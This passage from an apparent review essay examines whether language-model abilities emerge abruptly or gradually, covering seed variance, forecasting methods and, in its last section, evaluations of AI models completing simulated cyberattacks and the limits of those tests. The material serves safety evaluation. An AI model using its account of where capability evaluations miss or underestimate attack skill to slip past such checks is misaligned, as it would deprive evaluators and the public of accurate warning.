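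Log-likelihood also depends on whether a model follows the answer format. A model that divides all its probability evenly among the four answer letters has a loss of 1.39 on the correct one. A model that gives each letter 1% and the rest to other text has a loss of 4.6, though neither model favors the correct answer over the others. Dividing the correct letter's probability by the total for all four would remove the effect of format, and anyone with the 80 models could then check whether two clusters remain.

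A reset also differs from a fresh training run because all 80 models inherit the same earlier layers, with whatever knowledge and skills Qwen acquired before the reset. The experiment can show that relearning the last steps of a computation has two typical outcomes, but not how much the models from 80 full training runs would differ in knowledge, or when each would first learn the format.

At 10% MMLU data, every run of the larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored around 25% or better. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they also trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for only two, so the longer training could be the reason. They report 80 resets for both models in the main text but 20 for the larger one in the appendix. With only 20, a model that fails in one run out of ten would still have a 12% chance of showing no failures.

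### Failed runs may have learned something else

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model can form this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Every question in the training data fits both rules, but only the second rule gives the correct question for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move."

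Across 80 seeds, models with three layers clustered at about 70% accuracy on such sentences, which means that they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. The larger models were more consistent in applying a rule, but the seed determined which rule they learned.

This experiment also shows that the odds of success can change abruptly, so averages over seeds don't always rise gently. The researchers varied the share of the other training sentences that had a structure favouring the correct rule. When that share reached 10%, the mean over all 80 runs jumped from near zero to about 80%.

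Competition between solutions may explain why runs split into two groups. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a one-layer transformer on lists of items with labels. It could predict the last item's label either by memorising every label in the training data or by looking the item up earlier in the list. As memorising reduces the error, it also weakens the training signal for looking items up, so that ability never develops if memorising finishes first. With far fewer than about 10,000 different items, the networks memorised, and with far more they learned to look items up. Close to that number, some runs memorised and others learned to look items up.

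In their theory, the time it takes to learn to look things up depends exponentially on the initial weights, so a small difference in those weights can decide the race. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports the same kind of split in another small transformer. Near its threshold, each of 64 runs on the same data either found the general solution early or had not found it after 50,000 iterations. Slowing the learning of the general solution moved the threshold, as expected if learning is a race.

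Model size and chance can both affect the timing of a jump if each run has to learn the skill before a deadline, such as the end of training or the moment a rival solution takes over. Suppose larger models typically learn the skill faster, but individual runs vary around the typical time. If the standard deviation of that variation is a factor of 2, the typical time has to fall about sixfold for the success rate to rise from 10% to 90%. If it is a factor of only 1.1, a 1.28-fold fall is enough. Size changes the probability of success in both cases, but in the second case chance matters over such a narrow range of sizes that most experimenters would miss it.

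### The step at which a task is learned

The Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied show the same randomness during training. The step at which a run learned the copying task varied widely among models of the same size, but it came earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the task, while some runs of smaller models did not. Baherwani and colleagues attribute this to the time a model needs to find the relevant attention patterns.

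Even if the true success rate were only 74%, ten runs out of ten would succeed one time in 20. The copying task also used only one prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues later compared several strings in the 410-million-parameter models, they could use only seven of the ten runs, because the other three each failed to copy at least one of the strings.

"Earlier" also refers to training steps. Each step takes roughly 2.6 times as much arithmetic at 410 million parameters as at 160 million, so the larger model would use more compute to reach the same point even if it needed half as many steps.

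The training data can shift the timing too. In a side experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models from four sets of initial weights, with and without a preliminary stage on artificial sequences. The preliminary stage tended to help models learn sooner to complete a word seen earlier in the prompt, but it had no consistent effect on continuing a numbered list. The researchers acknowledge that four sets of initial weights are too few to measure the effect when runs vary this much.

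### Why token learning times look repeatable

These results seem to conflict with the studies of single tokens, in which learning times agreed well between runs. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84. Wang and colleagues show similar agreement, but only for representative tokens.

A correlation across a million tokens mainly reflects the large differences between common and rare words. Suppose that learning times have a standard deviation of 0.5 across tokens on a log10 scale. With a correlation of 0.84, differences between runs would account for 16% of the variance, which is a standard deviation of 0.2 on the same scale. In about a third of cases, two runs would learn the same token at steps that differ by a factor of 1.9 or more. So different runs can learn things in nearly the same order even when the timing of each one varies considerably. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability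 Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found this pattern in six model sizes with three seeds each. Models always learned easy tasks before hard ones, but the step at which they learned a given hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds.

The measure also hides failures, because Chang and colleagues define learning time relative to a token's lowest loss in each run. Every token therefore gets a learning time, even in a run where the model never learns to predict it well. If a token's final losses formed two clusters across runs, the correlation of learning times might not show it.

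Their data suggests that luck matters most for tokens that the models learned later and those that still had high loss at the end, because these differed more between runs. The runs were most alike when they were predicting words from overall frequency alone. They then diverged as they learned from longer stretches of context, and slowly converged again. Every run gets the same word frequencies from its training data, but each has to find the right tokens in a long context separately. Baherwani and colleagues think this search makes the timing random.

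The tests also differ in what they require. The token studies use new text of the same kind as the training data, where better predictions always lower the training loss. The addition and grammar tests measure behaviour that the training data doesn't fully determine, so a run can learn a method that fits the data perfectly and still fail the test. If this explains the split, all runs should learn benchmark questions that resemble the training text at similar steps, but only some runs should learn questions that require a method to extend to new cases.

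Ordinary benchmark results are consistent with a mixture of model size and chance. van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was similar across the ten seeds at each size, apart from two unstable runs at 410 million parameters. The seeds agreed much less on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For four-option questions with evenly spread answers, two runs would therefore differ on about 37% of the questions. Many of those disagreements are probably near-ties between options rather than skills that one run has and the other lacks. The runs are public, so researchers can check this by comparing the probability that all ten models of a given size assign to a question's correct answer. Those probabilities would form one broad cluster if the options were nearly tied, and two clusters if only some runs had learned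 the skill.

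## How well can transitions be predicted from smaller or less-trained models?

To forecast a transition, researchers need a signal in smaller or less-trained models that still holds in the larger or more-trained one. They have tried success rates, scores after extra training, and measurements inside the network. Most of these methods assume that each item improves gradually, so a correct forecast is some evidence that items do. That evidence is stronger when the forecast spans a larger increase in compute. If an item takes a hundredfold increase to go from 10% to 90%, a forecast for a model with 2.5 times the compute covers only a fifth of that distance on a logarithmic axis, and almost any smooth curve would predict the result well.

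### Coding problems grouped by difficulty

The best-known early forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that a computer marks by running tests on the model's code. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its predictions before training finished. For a group of problems, it assumed that

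−(mean of ln p) = a · C^−k

where p is the success rate on each problem, C is training compute, and a and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It describes its forecast for the third-easiest group as very accurate and its forecasts for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It does not report the size of the forecast errors.

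A thousandfold gap is far larger than in most later work, but the choice of problems made prediction easier. The formula uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. This excludes problems that small models never solve, whose transitions would be hardest to foresee. The formula also predicts the mean logarithm of the success rate rather than the share of problems solved. Success rates of 50% and 50% on two problems give the same mean logarithm as 25% and 100%, but the average success rates are 50% and 62.5%. OpenAI adds that performance on a single problem occasionally got worse with scale, so the forecast holds for groups of problems but not necessarily for each problem in them.

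The same report contains a counterexample. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given its expected value. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the worked examples in the prompt all describe good bets that won or bad bets that lost, while the question describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. A model that has learned to judge by the outcome will get it wrong. Among earlier models, accuracy fell as size increased, so extending the trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI published neither the model's size nor details of its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the reversal came from scale or from something else.

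### Counting attempts until one succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to bring the hardest problems back in by measuring very small success rates. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is

PU = r / K

If r is 1 and the first correct answer comes on the 250th attempt, the estimate is 0.4%. The method uses few samples on easy questions and many on hard ones, up to 10,000 attempts per question for HumanEval and 100,000 for other tasks. It works only where blind guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple choice.

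Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate of the success rate, meaning the value that makes the observed result most probable. But with r = 1 the estimate is too high on average, because an early lucky success raises it so much. For a true success rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, and for a true rate of 0.01% it is about nine times the true rate. This would make small models look better than they are and flatten the curve. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) with r of at least 2 would remove the bias. The coding results may not have this bias, since the success rates that Hu and colleagues list for two HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, as they would be if each problem got a fixed 1,600 attempts.

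To extrapolate, they use the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues had used in 2023 to explain late jumps in exact match. If the loss on every token of an answer falls as the same power of model size N, and could eventually reach zero, then

PU = exp(−c · N^−α)

and ln(−ln PU) is a straight line against ln N. Every item that obeys this law improves gradually.

They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and the other on a mixture of code and text. They fitted the law to the six smaller models in each series and used it to forecast the success rate of the largest. They made one forecast by fitting the average over the whole test, and another by fitting each question separately and then averaging the results. For questions that small models almost never solve, the second method used the loss on a reference answer.

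| Test (training data) | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% (9% too high) | 5.99% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval (mixture) | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding (mixture) | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie (mixture) | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

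Hu and colleagues emphasise the error of 0.05%, but it is partly luck. With 1,600 attempts per problem, sampling noise alone would give the measured rate a standard error of up to 0.8% of its value. An error of a few per cent is still good, and Emoji Movie, which asks the model to name a film from a row of emoji, is a standard example of an emergent ability.

The forecasts extrapolate only a short way, though, since the largest model used about 2.5 times as much training compute as the next largest. All the success rates in the table are also below 6%, so the forecasts cover the start of most transitions but not the steep part.

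Question-by-question fitting also provides the success rates of several models on a single benchmark problem, which this literature rarely reports. On an easy HumanEval problem, the rates for six models, from the smallest to the one with 1.5 billion parameters, were 0.4%, 5%, 35%, 36%, 57% and 80%. The rate passed 10% before the model with 0.24 billion parameters and was still below 90% at 1.5 billion. If it eventually reaches 100%, the transition spans at least a factor of 6.4 in parameters and 41 in compute, which is wide. The rise was also uneven, since the rate jumped from 5% to 35% in one step and then barely changed in the next. Each size was trained once, so differences between runs could explain the stall. On a harder problem, the three smallest models never succeeded and the next three scored 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81%. Hu and colleagues chose these two problems to illustrate a difference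 in difficulty, and they report that some other problems deviated from the law.

### Tasks that speed up

Their method did less well on eight BIG-bench tasks that test whether a model can pick up an odd pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, success rose faster and faster relative to the fitted law, so a straight line through the small models would have underestimated the large ones. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to all these results afterwards and did not attempt a forecast.

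They also prove that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step obeys the law, the logarithms of the steps' success rates add up, and

ln(−ln PU) = ln(Σ c_i · N^−α_i)

which curves the other way. The steps that improve fastest lift the success rate early on, and then the slowest step holds it back. So the multiplication of many token probabilities, which accounts for late jumps in exact match, predicts a slowdown here.

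Their preferred explanation is that a network contains several circuits that can solve the task, each improving at its own rate, and the best one determines the result. Suppose one circuit has −ln p = 5·N^−0.1 and another has −ln p = 50/N, where p is the probability of success and N is model size relative to the smallest model. The first circuit succeeds 0.7% of the time at N = 1 and 1.9% at N = 10, and is the better of the two at both sizes. Extending its curve to N = 100 gives a forecast of 4.3%, but at that size the second circuit, which did not determine the smaller models' results, succeeds 61% of the time. The forecast is too low by a factor of 14 even though both circuits improve smoothly.

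A curve that combines two circuits fits the five tasks better than the original law, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two. Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial. The acceleration could also come from individual questions switching abruptly, if many of a task's questions did so at similar model sizes. Hu and colleagues fitted only the average over 20 questions per task, so their results can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

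### How far success rates can be extrapolated

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the reach of such forecasts more systematically in their 2025 study of written answers. They took the largest Pythia model, trained with 2.16·10^22 FLOPs, as the target and tried to forecast its results on the GSM8K word problems from checkpoints below some limit on compute. They then raised the limit step by step. This is called backtesting, because the result is already known but the fit doesn't use it. Their simplest law is

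−ln(pass@k) = E + B/C^α

where pass@k is averaged over the problems, and E, B and α are fitted separately for each k.

For one attempt or 100, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included checkpoints within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at around 10% of −ln(pass@k). For a true success rate of 5%, that would mean a forecast between 3.7% and 6.7%. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed checkpoints within a factor of about 30. With a larger gap, the error grew and the fitted constants were unstable. A factor of 100 is about 40 times the gap that Hu and colleagues covered, but a tenth of the one that OpenAI reported.

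The law can forecast well within this range and still fail beyond it. For single attempts at GSM8K, the fitted value of E is about 2, which caps the success rate at e^−2, or 14%, however much compute goes into training. A second law, which treats parameters and training tokens separately, gives an E of 3.87 and a cap of 2%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the two caps should be equal in theory, and the two laws forecast the largest Pythia model about equally well. In 2023, OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-4, although its training data included part of GSM8K's training set. The caps therefore describe Pythia and its training recipe. Using them in 2022 to predict whether language models would ever do school mathematics would have given a badly wrong answer, even if no item changed abruptly.

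A third law replaces compute with the probability the model gives to a reference solution. Its constants were stable even when the fit used only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, but on MATH they were stable over a factor of only about 100. The backtest used the target model's measured probability for the reference solutions. A real forecaster would have to predict that probability, because it can't be measured until the model is trained. Even with the measured value, the law was no more accurate overall than the other two.

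### Finetuning brings the onset forward

None of this works on a benchmark where small models score exactly at the level of guessing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows that finetuning, which is further training on examples of one task, can provide a signal there. The study compared the scores of checkpoints from OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, before and after finetuning. In both cases, performance stayed flat until pretraining loss had fallen to a certain point and then climbed. Finetuning made the climb start in weaker models, and using more finetuning examples made it start in even weaker ones.

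They describe the flat stretch and the climb with two straight lines:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope of the climb, and E is the loss at which the climb starts. The starting point depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c

To make the forecast, the researchers finetune weak checkpoints on different-sized subsets of the data and fit all the constants together. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt and calculate E. The resulting E is the loss at which a model should start to succeed without finetuning.

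Snell and colleagues fitted this law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which were at or near chance, and used the larger models to check it. On all four benchmarks, the forecast came within 0.1 of the true onset in loss. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the forecast would still succeed by that standard:

| Benchmark | Content | How far ahead, in training compute |
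|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

How much these gaps mean depends on the tolerance of 0.1 in loss. Snell and colleagues estimate that, in the LLaMA 2 family, lowering the loss by 0.15 from the 70-billion-parameter model's would take a model with 325 billion parameters. At that rate, a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in model size. The OpenLLaMA models are smaller, and loss falls faster at small sizes, so the tolerance probably covers a narrower range of sizes there. But on CoLA and CommonsenseQA, that range may not be much narrower than the full distance the forecast covers. The GSM8K figure also comes from the earliest successful forecast in its series, and a later one narrowly failed.

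Larger OpenLLaMA models had already begun to improve on the four benchmarks, and Snell and colleagues used the same four to compare several forms of the law. They made one forecast whose answer they didn't know. On APPS, a hard set of programming problems, the untuned LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% of problems. The finetuned versions did better, and the researchers used their results to predict that success would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Checking this would take a larger model trained on LLaMA 2's data. Repeated sampling would at least give a second estimate, since the untuned success rates are low but not zero.

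The method forecasts when an average score will start to rise, so it works equally well whether performance on the individual questions improves abruptly or gradually. Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning moves the start of the rise. Finetuning may speed up a change inside the network or bring out something the model could already do. If it mainly teaches the model how to answer, the method forecasts when an ordinary prompt will be enough to bring out the ability, which could have developed long before.

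### Skill frequencies and internal precursors

The quantization model suggests a different approach. If the time to learn a skill depends on how often the training data calls for it, being able to measure that frequency would let us predict when a model will learn the skill. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.81 for this relationship on parity problems. With that exponent, a threefold error in the estimated frequency would change the predicted time by a factor of 2.4, which is tolerable.

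It is difficult to count how often a fact or skill appears in training data. Gu and colleagues could count facts in the biographies because they had invented them. For existing language models, they had to rely on Wikipedia page visits as a proxy, and they looked for the relation in finished models rather than predicting it for a new one. Skills are harder to count than facts. Carrying in addition, for example, can occur in invoices, code and sports results, and nobody knows which of these would contribute to a model's score on a benchmark.

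Internal precursors have a similar limitation. Barak and colleagues tracked hidden progress on parity, and Nanda and colleagues did the same for modular addition, but both groups could do so only because they already knew the solution the network would reach. Induction heads give little warning even when researchers know to look for them, because they form while in-context learning is improving.

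As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have used either approach to forecast when a larger language model would gain a real capability. A fair test would fix the measure on one model, apply it to a larger one that still fails the task, and record the predicted training step in advance.

### Forecasts that fail

The methods above were tested mostly on tasks that suited them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) instead tested whether performance followed a simple exponential curve in validation loss (the model's average loss on text kept out of training) on all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. It did on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend, or improved abruptly.

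This tests whether one family of curves fits, so a task could fail it and still be predictable in some other way. Of the five kinds of failure, only breakthroughs look like abrupt change, and Lourie and colleagues describe even those as following something like a sigmoid, which can be steep or gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that none of the 46 tasks required written answers. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues identified the probability that models give to wrong options as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. That probability could account for many of the noisy and reversing curves.

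Other failures came from the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The two studies differed in details such as prompt wording and the number of answer choices. The yes-or-no benchmark BoolQ showed no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. If changing the number of answer choices changes a curve's shape, that shape can't be evidence of a sudden change in the model.

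Forecasts also depend on the training data. Forecasts based on loss require measuring loss on the same text for every model, and the choice of text can reverse the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the web collection RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Snell and colleagues correctly forecast that the second version of OpenLLaMA, which had different training data, would start improving on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. But they had to finetune checkpoints of both versions, and a forecast made for one would have been wrong for the other.

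Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, causes failures that have nothing to do with model size. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of post-trained models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid curve relating score to training compute, set so that 98% of models should score below it. They fitted each curve to models released in one period and tested it on models from the next, within the range of compute that both periods covered.

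On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line was within two percentage points of 98%. On the hardest problems in MATH, and to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions, too many new models scored above the line. These models used no more compute than the models used to fit the line, so a threshold in scale can't explain their scores. Better data or post-training is a more likely explanation, especially since pretrained models without post-training score far below the line on these two benchmarks but close to it on a test of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested the line on later models, not larger ones, so their result for the four stable benchmarks is little evidence of how far the line would hold at higher compute.

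Small models can also mislead because their developers tuned them badly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The law was accurate with 256 combinations of training settings tried at each size, but unreliable with 16, and with four no law was visible. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random settings at each size therefore gives a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the large one. The small model will usually look worse than it should, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The paper measured loss, not task scores, but a badly tuned model would often do worse on tasks too.

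That leaves only the breakthrough tasks among the 46, and the five on which Hu and colleagues saw success accelerate, as failures that could be due to abrupt items. Even these results are averages over questions, and most come from one training run at each size, so chance can decide whether a model has learned the skill. Fitting each question separately over several runs would help identify the cause. If the law held on small models but failed on the same questions at the same size in every run, with the training data and prompts unchanged, an abrupt change on those questions would be a serious possibility.

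## What does each answer imply for forecasting dangerous capabilities?

An evaluator testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself needs to know whether it can succeed completely even once. A model that fails 99 times and succeeds once has an average score of 1%, which looks negligible on a benchmark, but the one successful attack still does its full damage. A dangerous capability is therefore more like a single item marked right or wrong than like an aggregate score.

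An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a low success rate only means that the attacker needs more attempts, as long as failures have no other consequences. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

### Surprise or poor measurement?

Ganguli and colleagues reported GPT-3's jump in arithmetic in a 2022 paper. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, summarise that paper's safety conclusion as a warning that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grow. Smooth scaling laws offer little protection against this. A developer can use them to forecast that a larger model will predict text better, and so may be worth building, but not which abilities it will gain. The developer may discover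 those only after training or releasing the model.

By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and too few questions. If they are right, evaluators can avoid most surprises by giving partial credit and sampling more answers.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A better scoring method prevents a surprise only if evaluators choose it before the dangerous model exists, which is harder for a cyberattack than for four-digit addition. A model can spend hours attacking a company network and can succeed in many ways, so evaluators have no single reference answer whose probability they could track across smaller models.

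The alternative is to run the whole attempt many times, which is expensive. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, it would cost about $255,000 to run the 3,000 attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the success rate is one in a thousand. Whether those attempts would give any warning depends on how success on the individual task changes with scale.

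### Gradual items under a strict score

Suppose an attack has 20 necessary stages, a model passes each with the same probability, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of full success is then the per-stage probability raised to the 20th power, as with exact match on a 20-token answer. The table compares this chance with two partial-credit scores. For the first, an evaluator sets up each stage separately and counts how many the model passes. For the second, the model starts from the beginning and the evaluator counts the stages it completes before its first failure.

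| Success rate per stage | Stages passed when tested separately | Stages completed before a failure | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 | 2.3 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 4.0 | 1 in 87 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 7.9 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 12.2 | 36% |

An evaluator who makes 100 attempts per model and records only full successes will probably see none from the model in the first row and about 12 from the model in the third. Someone who tests the stages separately will see the score rise from 14 to 16 to 18, and can extrapolate that trend long before the first full success. At $85 an attempt, each success would cost an attacker about $106,000 with the model in the first row and $700 with the model in the third.

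Counting completed stages from the beginning also gives warning, but the average is easy to misread. A model that completes 7.9 of 20 stages on average already completes all 20 in 12% of attempts, even though its average is less than half the total.

Partial credit helps forecasting only if it covers the step that limits the model's performance. Steele and Katz gave models tasks that required combining facts from different parts of a set of documents, and separately measured what share of the relevant facts each model found. LLaMA-2 13B found 82% of the facts but solved 20% of the tasks, while LLaMA-3 8B found 92% and solved 80%. Each model was given only 15 such tasks, so the success rates are rough. Still, an evaluator who measured only fact-finding would have missed most of the difference between the models, which seems to have come from combining the facts.

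### Abrupt items with scattered onsets

Suppose that models go from never solving a dangerous task to always solving it at a scale specific to that task, and that the next step in scale will let them solve 50 of the 1,000 tasks they can't do now. If these transitions are spread fairly evenly across scales, a forecaster who has seen models gain about 50 tasks at each previous step can predict the number well. But without other information, the forecaster can only give each task a 5% chance of being one of the 50.

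That may be of little use to someone responsible for one particular danger, but the share is more informative for someone responsible for several. If ten of the 1,000 tasks are dangerous, the chance that at least one of them becomes solvable at the next step is about 40%, and if 100 are dangerous, it is over 99%. The forecaster can then justify preparing for some dangerous ability without knowing which one it will be.

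Knowing how hard each task is would improve on the 5%, provided that forecasters estimated the difficulty before seeing the models' results. McFadyen and colleagues found that the tasks newer models solved for the first time tended to be harder, including on hacking challenges. However, they measured a task's difficulty by its median success rate across all the models they tested. A task that only the newest models can solve will automatically have a low median, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the order in which models would solve the tasks.

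The time a human expert needs is an independent measure of a task's difficulty. The AI Security Institute uses it for its shorter hacking tasks, but warns in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, while they easily complete others that people find hard. Human time is therefore only a rough guide to how tasks rank in difficulty for models.

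### What a string of failures is worth

If the ability to do a task appears abruptly as models grow, the success rate is zero both just before the onset and long before it, so failures in smaller models don't show how far away the onset is. If success rises gradually, the same failures are reassuring, because a model close to having the ability would occasionally succeed.

The difference depends on the transition width. Take a task on which a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and assume that success follows a logistic curve in training compute. The odds of success are then multiplied by 81 each time compute grows by the transition width. The next model's success rate would be:

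| Transition width | After twofold more compute | After tenfold more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 91% |
| 2 | 7.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.26 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

A test result that would justify a tenfold increase in compute for a task with a width of 100 would not justify one for a task with a width of 3. No one has measured these widths for dangerous tasks, and few measurements exist even for ordinary benchmark questions. An evaluator who treats one model's failure as evidence that the next model will be safe is therefore relying on an unmeasured width.

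### Onset by chance

If training runs of the same size split into those that learn an ability and those that don't, the forecast has to be a probability. Zhao and colleagues argue that anyone extrapolating to larger models must predict both how likely a run is to learn the ability and how well a successful run will perform. Suppose a quarter of runs learn a task and then succeed at it 60% of the time, while the rest always fail. The average success rate is 15%, but no model will perform at that level, so an evaluator who prepares for it will be wrong whether or not the run learns the task.

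If one training run doesn't produce a dangerous ability, other runs at the same model size still might. If 30% of runs at some size learn the ability, a single run will lack it 70% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true share is below 10%, a developer would need 29 runs in a row without the ability, and no developer will train a frontier model that many times.

A developer deciding whether to release one model can rely on that model's test results, even if other training runs would have turned out differently. But it would be a mistake to apply those results to a retrained model of the same size or to a competitor's model. If five developers each train one model at this size, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of the models has the ability is 83%. Developers who share data and methods will probably get more similar results, so the true figure could be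 lower.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

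Step counts gave some warning here. Suppose every step is equally hard and a run stops at its first failure. An average of 8 steps then implies a 2.5% chance of finishing, 16 steps implies 22%, and 22 steps implies 46%. Under these assumptions, Opus 4.6 was already close to finishing occasionally when it averaged only half the steps. It finished none of its ten runs, which is consistent with a 22% chance, since ten straight failures would then happen about 9% of the time. Someone who recorded only whether each run finished would have seen successes go from zero to three in ten without warning.

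The warning came only about two months ahead, though, since Opus 4.6 came out in February and Mythos Preview in April. It was also not very precise, because both models finished less often than their step counts imply. With only ten runs each, this could be bad luck, but more likely some steps are harder than others. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and found that it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the trajectory doesn't show whether a stalled model lacked the skill for that step or the ability to keep planning over a long attempt. If it lacked one skill, learning that skill could produce a sudden jump.

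The improvement between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview could also be partly luck. If they were equally capable, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the earlier one had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely.

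These tests provide little evidence about whether a capability's onset depends on chance in training. Ten attempts by one model show how much its answers vary, but not whether another training run would have produced a model that could finish. The tests also don't show the range of compute over which the transition happens, because the models come from different companies and generations and differ in training data and methods as well as size.

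Scores also depend on computation at test time. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation allowed per attempt, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues later found two exceptions on The Last Ones. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed unable to get further however many tokens it used, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint levelled off near the top. For the models in between, a low score may partly reflect the evaluators' limit on computation.

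### Trends that kept changing

AISI also tracks an aggregate trend, the length of the hacking tasks (measured in human expert time) that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. The length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so the revision roughly doubled the one-year forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

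When models start solving different tasks at different times, the aggregate score should be easier to forecast than results on single tasks, but this record shows that even the aggregate can be hard to forecast. This is partly because the test has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. Because they fail so few of the long tasks, the tests can't measure how much further the models' abilities extend.

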